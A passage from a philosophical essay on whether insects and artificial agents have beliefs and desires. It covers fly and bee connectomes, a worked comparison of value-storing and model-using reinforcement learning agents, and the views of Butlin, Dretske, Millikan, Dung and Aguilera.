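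*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a model of neural activity based on the adult fly's wiring. In the model, the neurons divided into small groups that were active independently, and stimulating one group had little effect outside it. Other studies had found short paths between almost any two neurons in the same wiring, which suggests instead that information spreads widely. The researchers say that only experiments on living flies can show how far signals travel.

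SciTechDaily reports that the June 2026 map shows local circuits, rather than a single command centre, controlling many of the fly's behaviours. This gives little reason to doubt that flies have beliefs. A person's spinal cord controls much of the movement in walking, yet she still walks to the fridge because she wants a beer. The more important question is whether the signals that start and steer the fly's local circuits depend on stored information.

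The fly may also be the wrong insect for this question, since most of the evidence for memories of places comes from bees and ants. One of the researchers behind the 2024 map told Popular Science, in *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain*, that connectomes of ants, mosquitoes and bees were coming. *Building a connectome of the insect brain's navigational center* (2026) describes a more efficient way to map the central complex, combining a coarse map of the whole region with detailed maps of small parts. Comparing species could show whether bees have connections that flies lack, for instance around the cells that Patel and colleagues think could store vectors.

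Such comparisons will need care because the mapped insects often differ in age, weight and behaviour as well as in species, according to The Transmitter's *Cross species connectome comparison shows uneven olfactory circuit evolution in flies*. Small differences can also matter a lot. About 95 per cent of the cells in the male fly's brain also occur in the female's, yet males court and females lay eggs. Lanese's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes circuits that both sexes have but that sometimes send the same signals to different destinations. A bee could therefore have a brain much like a fly's and still use its memories quite differently.

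It will be easier to find a shared store of information in a wiring map than to rule one out. Two circuits that look unconnected might still communicate through electrical synapses, neuropeptides or small branches that nobody has yet attached to their neurons. Researchers could check by silencing the cells that seem to hold a bee's memory of a flower patch. If she could then no longer fly to the patch, dance to direct other bees to it, or reach it from another feeding site, those behaviours would probably depend on the same store. If she lost only one of these abilities, it would be much harder to maintain that a single belief lay behind all three.

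## Whether an artificial agent of insect complexity would qualify

Artificial agents are a good check on the five tests because researchers can inspect the memory of an agent that passes and change a single entry, whereas they cannot read a bee's memory directly.

### Size and range

An artificial agent could match an insect in its number of units, its number of connections, or the range of things it does. AlexNet, an image-labelling network from 2012, has about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable connection strengths. It has more units than a fly has neurons but fewer than a honeybee has, and its number of connections is close to a fly's number of synapses, but it only sorts pictures into 1,000 categories.

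Aguilera (2013), in *Mindedness*, gives a biological example. (This is the Aguilera Dreyse who doubted that bees have a single concept of the hive.) The wall of the human gut contains about a hundred million neurons, which combine information from several sources and control the gut's movements largely without help from the brain. The gut has over a hundred times as many neurons as a honeybee's brain, but few people would say it has beliefs.

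Range of behaviour is a better guide, but a collection of separate routines, as in Brooks's layered robots, could also produce a wide range. The tests concern how an agent stores and uses information, and even tiny programs can differ in this.

### Three rooms

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in total. Some programs store only a value for each action, while others store a model of what each action leads to and calculate the values when needed.

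Suppose an agent starts each trip in a hall with an east door and a west door. The east room contains sugar, worth 10 points, and the west room contains water, worth 4. The agent consumes whatever is in the room it enters, and the trip ends.

The value-storing agent keeps four numbers, one for each door and one for consuming what is in each room. After every action it updates that action's value, Q, using the reward R it has just received and the value Q′ of the best action now open to it:

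Q becomes Q + 0.5(R + Q′ − Q)

Going through a door brings no reward, so a door's value comes from what lies behind it. With enough training, the values of the east door and the sugar both reach 10, and those of the west door and the water reach 4. An experimenter then makes the sugar worthless. The table shows the agent's values at the start of each trip.

| Trip | East door | Eating the sugar | West door | Choice |
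|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | East |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | East |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 | East |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 4 | East |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 4 | West |

The agent makes four useless trips. The first doesn't lower the value of the east door, because the agent goes through the door before it finds out about the sugar.

The model-using agent keeps six entries: where each door leads, what each room contains, and what sugar and water are worth. If the experimenter changes the value of sugar to 0, the agent compares it with water's value of 4 and goes west on the next trip, without first revisiting the east room. If thirst raises the value of water to 12, the agent also goes west, using the same entries about the rooms.

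In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung links these two designs to the difference between habits and goal-directed control, which Dickinson tested in rats. But the designs are easy to confuse. Suppose a value-storing agent receives its hunger level as an input and trains both when hungry and when full. It learns a set of values for each condition and switches between them as soon as its hunger changes. This looks like a change in what it wants, but the agent has only learned what to do in two situations.

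A separate reward table doesn't guarantee separate wants either. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) describes a program called R-Max that keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward to expect in each state. In the three rooms, the second table would record a value of 10 for the east room, not for sugar, so part of what it holds is information about the world. If the experimenter spoiled some sugar elsewhere and let R-Max taste it, the entry for the east room would stay the same, and R-Max would go east again.

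### A robot and a simulated fly

The table compares the two agents in the three rooms with the homing robot modelled on honeybee learning flights and the fly simulation built from the 2024 wiring map. The simulation does not include learning or hunger.

| Test | Value-storing agent | Model-using agent | Homing robot | Simulated fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | Yes, though it stores only a preference for a door | Yes | Yes, home is out of sight | No, it is silent until something stimulates it |
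| Shared use | No | Yes, for sugar and for water | No, it uses its vectors only to go home | No stored information to share |
| Separate wants | No | Yes | No, it has one goal | No |
| Recombination | No | Yes, any room with any contents | Partly, any direction with any distance | No |
| Error | Yes, if an outdated value counts as false | Yes, if someone swaps the sugar and water | Yes, if a stored vector is wrong | Only a false taste signal |

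The program with six entries does best, and the simulation with well over a hundred thousand neurons does worst. The simulation's poor result is weak evidence about real flies, because the researchers left out the parts of the fly that would matter most. A later version that faithfully added learning and hunger would pass whichever tests a fly passes.

The robot would need only small changes to do better. An engineer could have it store vectors to a charger and to a place where it collects samples, along with one variable for its battery level and another for how urgently someone needs samples. It could then go to either place from the other, and a low battery would send it to the charger without its having to learn anything new about where things are. Its situation would be much like that of the bee that knows one site for nectar and another for pollen.

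Carruthers requires a belief-desire architecture, which need not be made of nerve cells, so he should accept that the improved robot and the model-using agent qualify.

### Models inside trained agents

Nobody writes six entries into a neural network that learns by trial and error, so researchers have to find out whether it has learned anything like them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes one way to do this from the outside. The method works out the environment from an agent's goals and choices, the reverse of planning, which works out what to do from a goal and a description of the environment. The paper also ties the existence of a world model to how well the agent performs.

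An observer must see the agent pursue several goals to recover the whole environment from its behavior. If the agent only seeks sugar, the observer can learn which door leads to sugar but not where the water is. This supports the shared-use test, since an agent that does well on many different goals must have the information they all depend on. But it doesn't show that the agent stores this information in one place, because an observer could recover the same layout from an agent that used a list pairing "sugar" with "east" and "water" with "west". The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent may have learned a good model but plan badly with it.

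Other researchers look inside the network, typically by training a second program to read features of the situation from the network's activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this kind of approach to agents given no model, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a mechanism for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. If reward alone can produce planning, "model-free" describes how an agent learns and not necessarily what it ends up containing. Similarly, the discovery that dopamine adjusts the values of smells in flies doesn't show that a fly's brain stores only values.

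Agents built on language models differ from insects in size and training. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion connection strengths, more than 3,000 times the number of synapses in the 2024 map of the fly brain. It learned mainly by predicting the next word of human text. Butlin argued in 2022 that such models were not agents, because their outputs during training did not affect their next inputs. Developers have since trained many language models by reinforcement on long tasks in which each step affects the next, so those models count as agents by his criterion. Their behaviour is also harder to interpret than a bee's, because a model trained on millions of descriptions of people wanting things can produce similar descriptions whether or not it wants anything.

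### How the states got their jobs

Fred Dretske held that a state becomes a thought through learning. In Butlin's example, a bird sees red pellets, eats some and finds them palatable. A connection then forms between the visual state that correlates with red pellets and pecking. The connection formed because the state indicated red pellets, so the bird now pecks because of what the state represents. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but a designer connected that state to the heating.

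Butlin thinks this standard is too easy to satisfy. AlexNet learned to label pandas because some pattern of its activity correlated with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't pursue any goal. He also requires the learning to be sensitive to whether an action helps bring later rewards. A value-storing system already counts as an agent on this view, because the east door gained its value from the sugar behind it. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) define agency even more simply, as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Both standards are easier to meet than one that requires separate beliefs and desires.

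Making agency depend on a system's history has some odd results. If a programmer types in the model-using agent's six entries, and another copy of the program fills in the same entries by exploring, the two will behave identically, but Butlin would call only the second an agent. He also denies agency to a network that has only learned to copy a reinforcement learner's choices and, at least when it first appears, to a "swampman", an exact replica of a person that forms by chance. He accepts these results because he thinks an agent's past explains why it does what it does.

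Millikan's approach attributes representations to insects more readily than Dretske's, because natural selection can give a state its function without learning. *Portia* spiders plan detours that they never learned to plan, so they could count as representing a route on her account but not on his. The simulated fly is a harder case because, although selection shaped the original wiring, scientists copied it into a computer to study it, and the copy has never helped a simulation survive.

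These accounts raise a good question about any state that seems to represent something, but they don't exclude artificial agents in general, since a program can learn its own entries.

Butlin went further in 2023, arguing that model-based learners act for reasons because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung thinks this shows only goal-directed control. Dung holds that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but leaves open whether anything less would do. For belief, Dung adopts a standard from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak that resembles several of the five tests but also requires an agent to revise its information in light of new evidence. Bees do this when a flower patch runs out of nectar, and the exploring copy of the program could do it too. Dung thinks some present or near-future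 learning systems might meet the whole standard.

### Bodies with needs

Another view is that wanting requires a living body. Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living things, point out that even bacteria avoid what harms them, and so have a minimal goal of staying intact. If a program seeks sugar because someone typed the number 10 next to "sugar", that number has nothing to do with keeping the program intact, since the program would seek sawdust just as readily if someone typed 10 next to that.

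This is a real difference between the program and a hungry bee, but it is less clear that all wants depend on it. Bumblebees, for example, roll balls that meet no obvious need. A defender could reply that the capacity to want things evolved to serve bodily needs and then spread to other things. The robot with a low battery is a borderline case because it stops working if it doesn't recharge, but it doesn't repair or rebuild itself as a bee's body does.

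### The dilemma of the short program

A short program can pass all five tests. Either it has a few simple beliefs and desires, or passing the tests isn't enough to show that something has them.

Someone who takes the first option can point out that the tests are not trivial, since a thermostat and the value-storing agent both fail most of them. Carruthers says that mindedness comes in degrees, so crediting a program with two or three beliefs doesn't put it on a level with a bee. Nor does it mean that the program feels anything. In his slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that feeling good or bad involves representing things as good or bad, and treats consciousness as a separate matter. Being able to see how a program works is no better a reason to deny that it has beliefs than having a complete wiring map was in the case of insects.

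Aguilera takes the second option. He thinks we can explain a system's behaviour by describing how it processes information, without crediting it with a mind. People who credit insects with minds overlook this, in his view, when they show that reflexes and conditioning can't explain the behaviour and conclude that only beliefs and desires can. His examples are the Mars rovers *Opportunity* and *Curiosity*, which find their way around, control their own temperature and collect information about rocks. He thinks they run something like the architecture Carruthers describes, yet common sense doesn't credit them with minds.

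Common sense is weak evidence here, because most people don't know how a rover stores its goals. Aguilera's better argument is that explanations in terms of beliefs concern a whole agent and hold it to standards of rationality. He thinks this suggests that having beliefs takes a mind whose information is widely accessible, general and integrated. A navigation module might reason correctly about distances without there being a whole agent that reasons. This is a good reply to the case of the short program, but it probably excludes bees too, which he seems willing to accept.

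The six entries have another problem, which the tests were not designed to detect. The program's entry for sugar is about sugar only because the programmer labelled it that way. If we relabelled it "coal", the program would run exactly as before. The tests check how an agent uses its representations, on the assumption that it has them. A sceptic can therefore require that an agent's states get their content from its own senses and learning. The program in the three rooms would fail this requirement, but a cheap robot that found its own charger and learned the charger's location would meet it.

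Excluding that robot but not the bee would take a requirement that only the bee meets, and the most plausible one is bodily need. But bodily need is relevant to what an agent wants, not to whether its information about places is true. The robot would then have something like beliefs but no desires, so we could no longer explain its trip to the charger by saying that it believed the charger was there and wanted to reach it.
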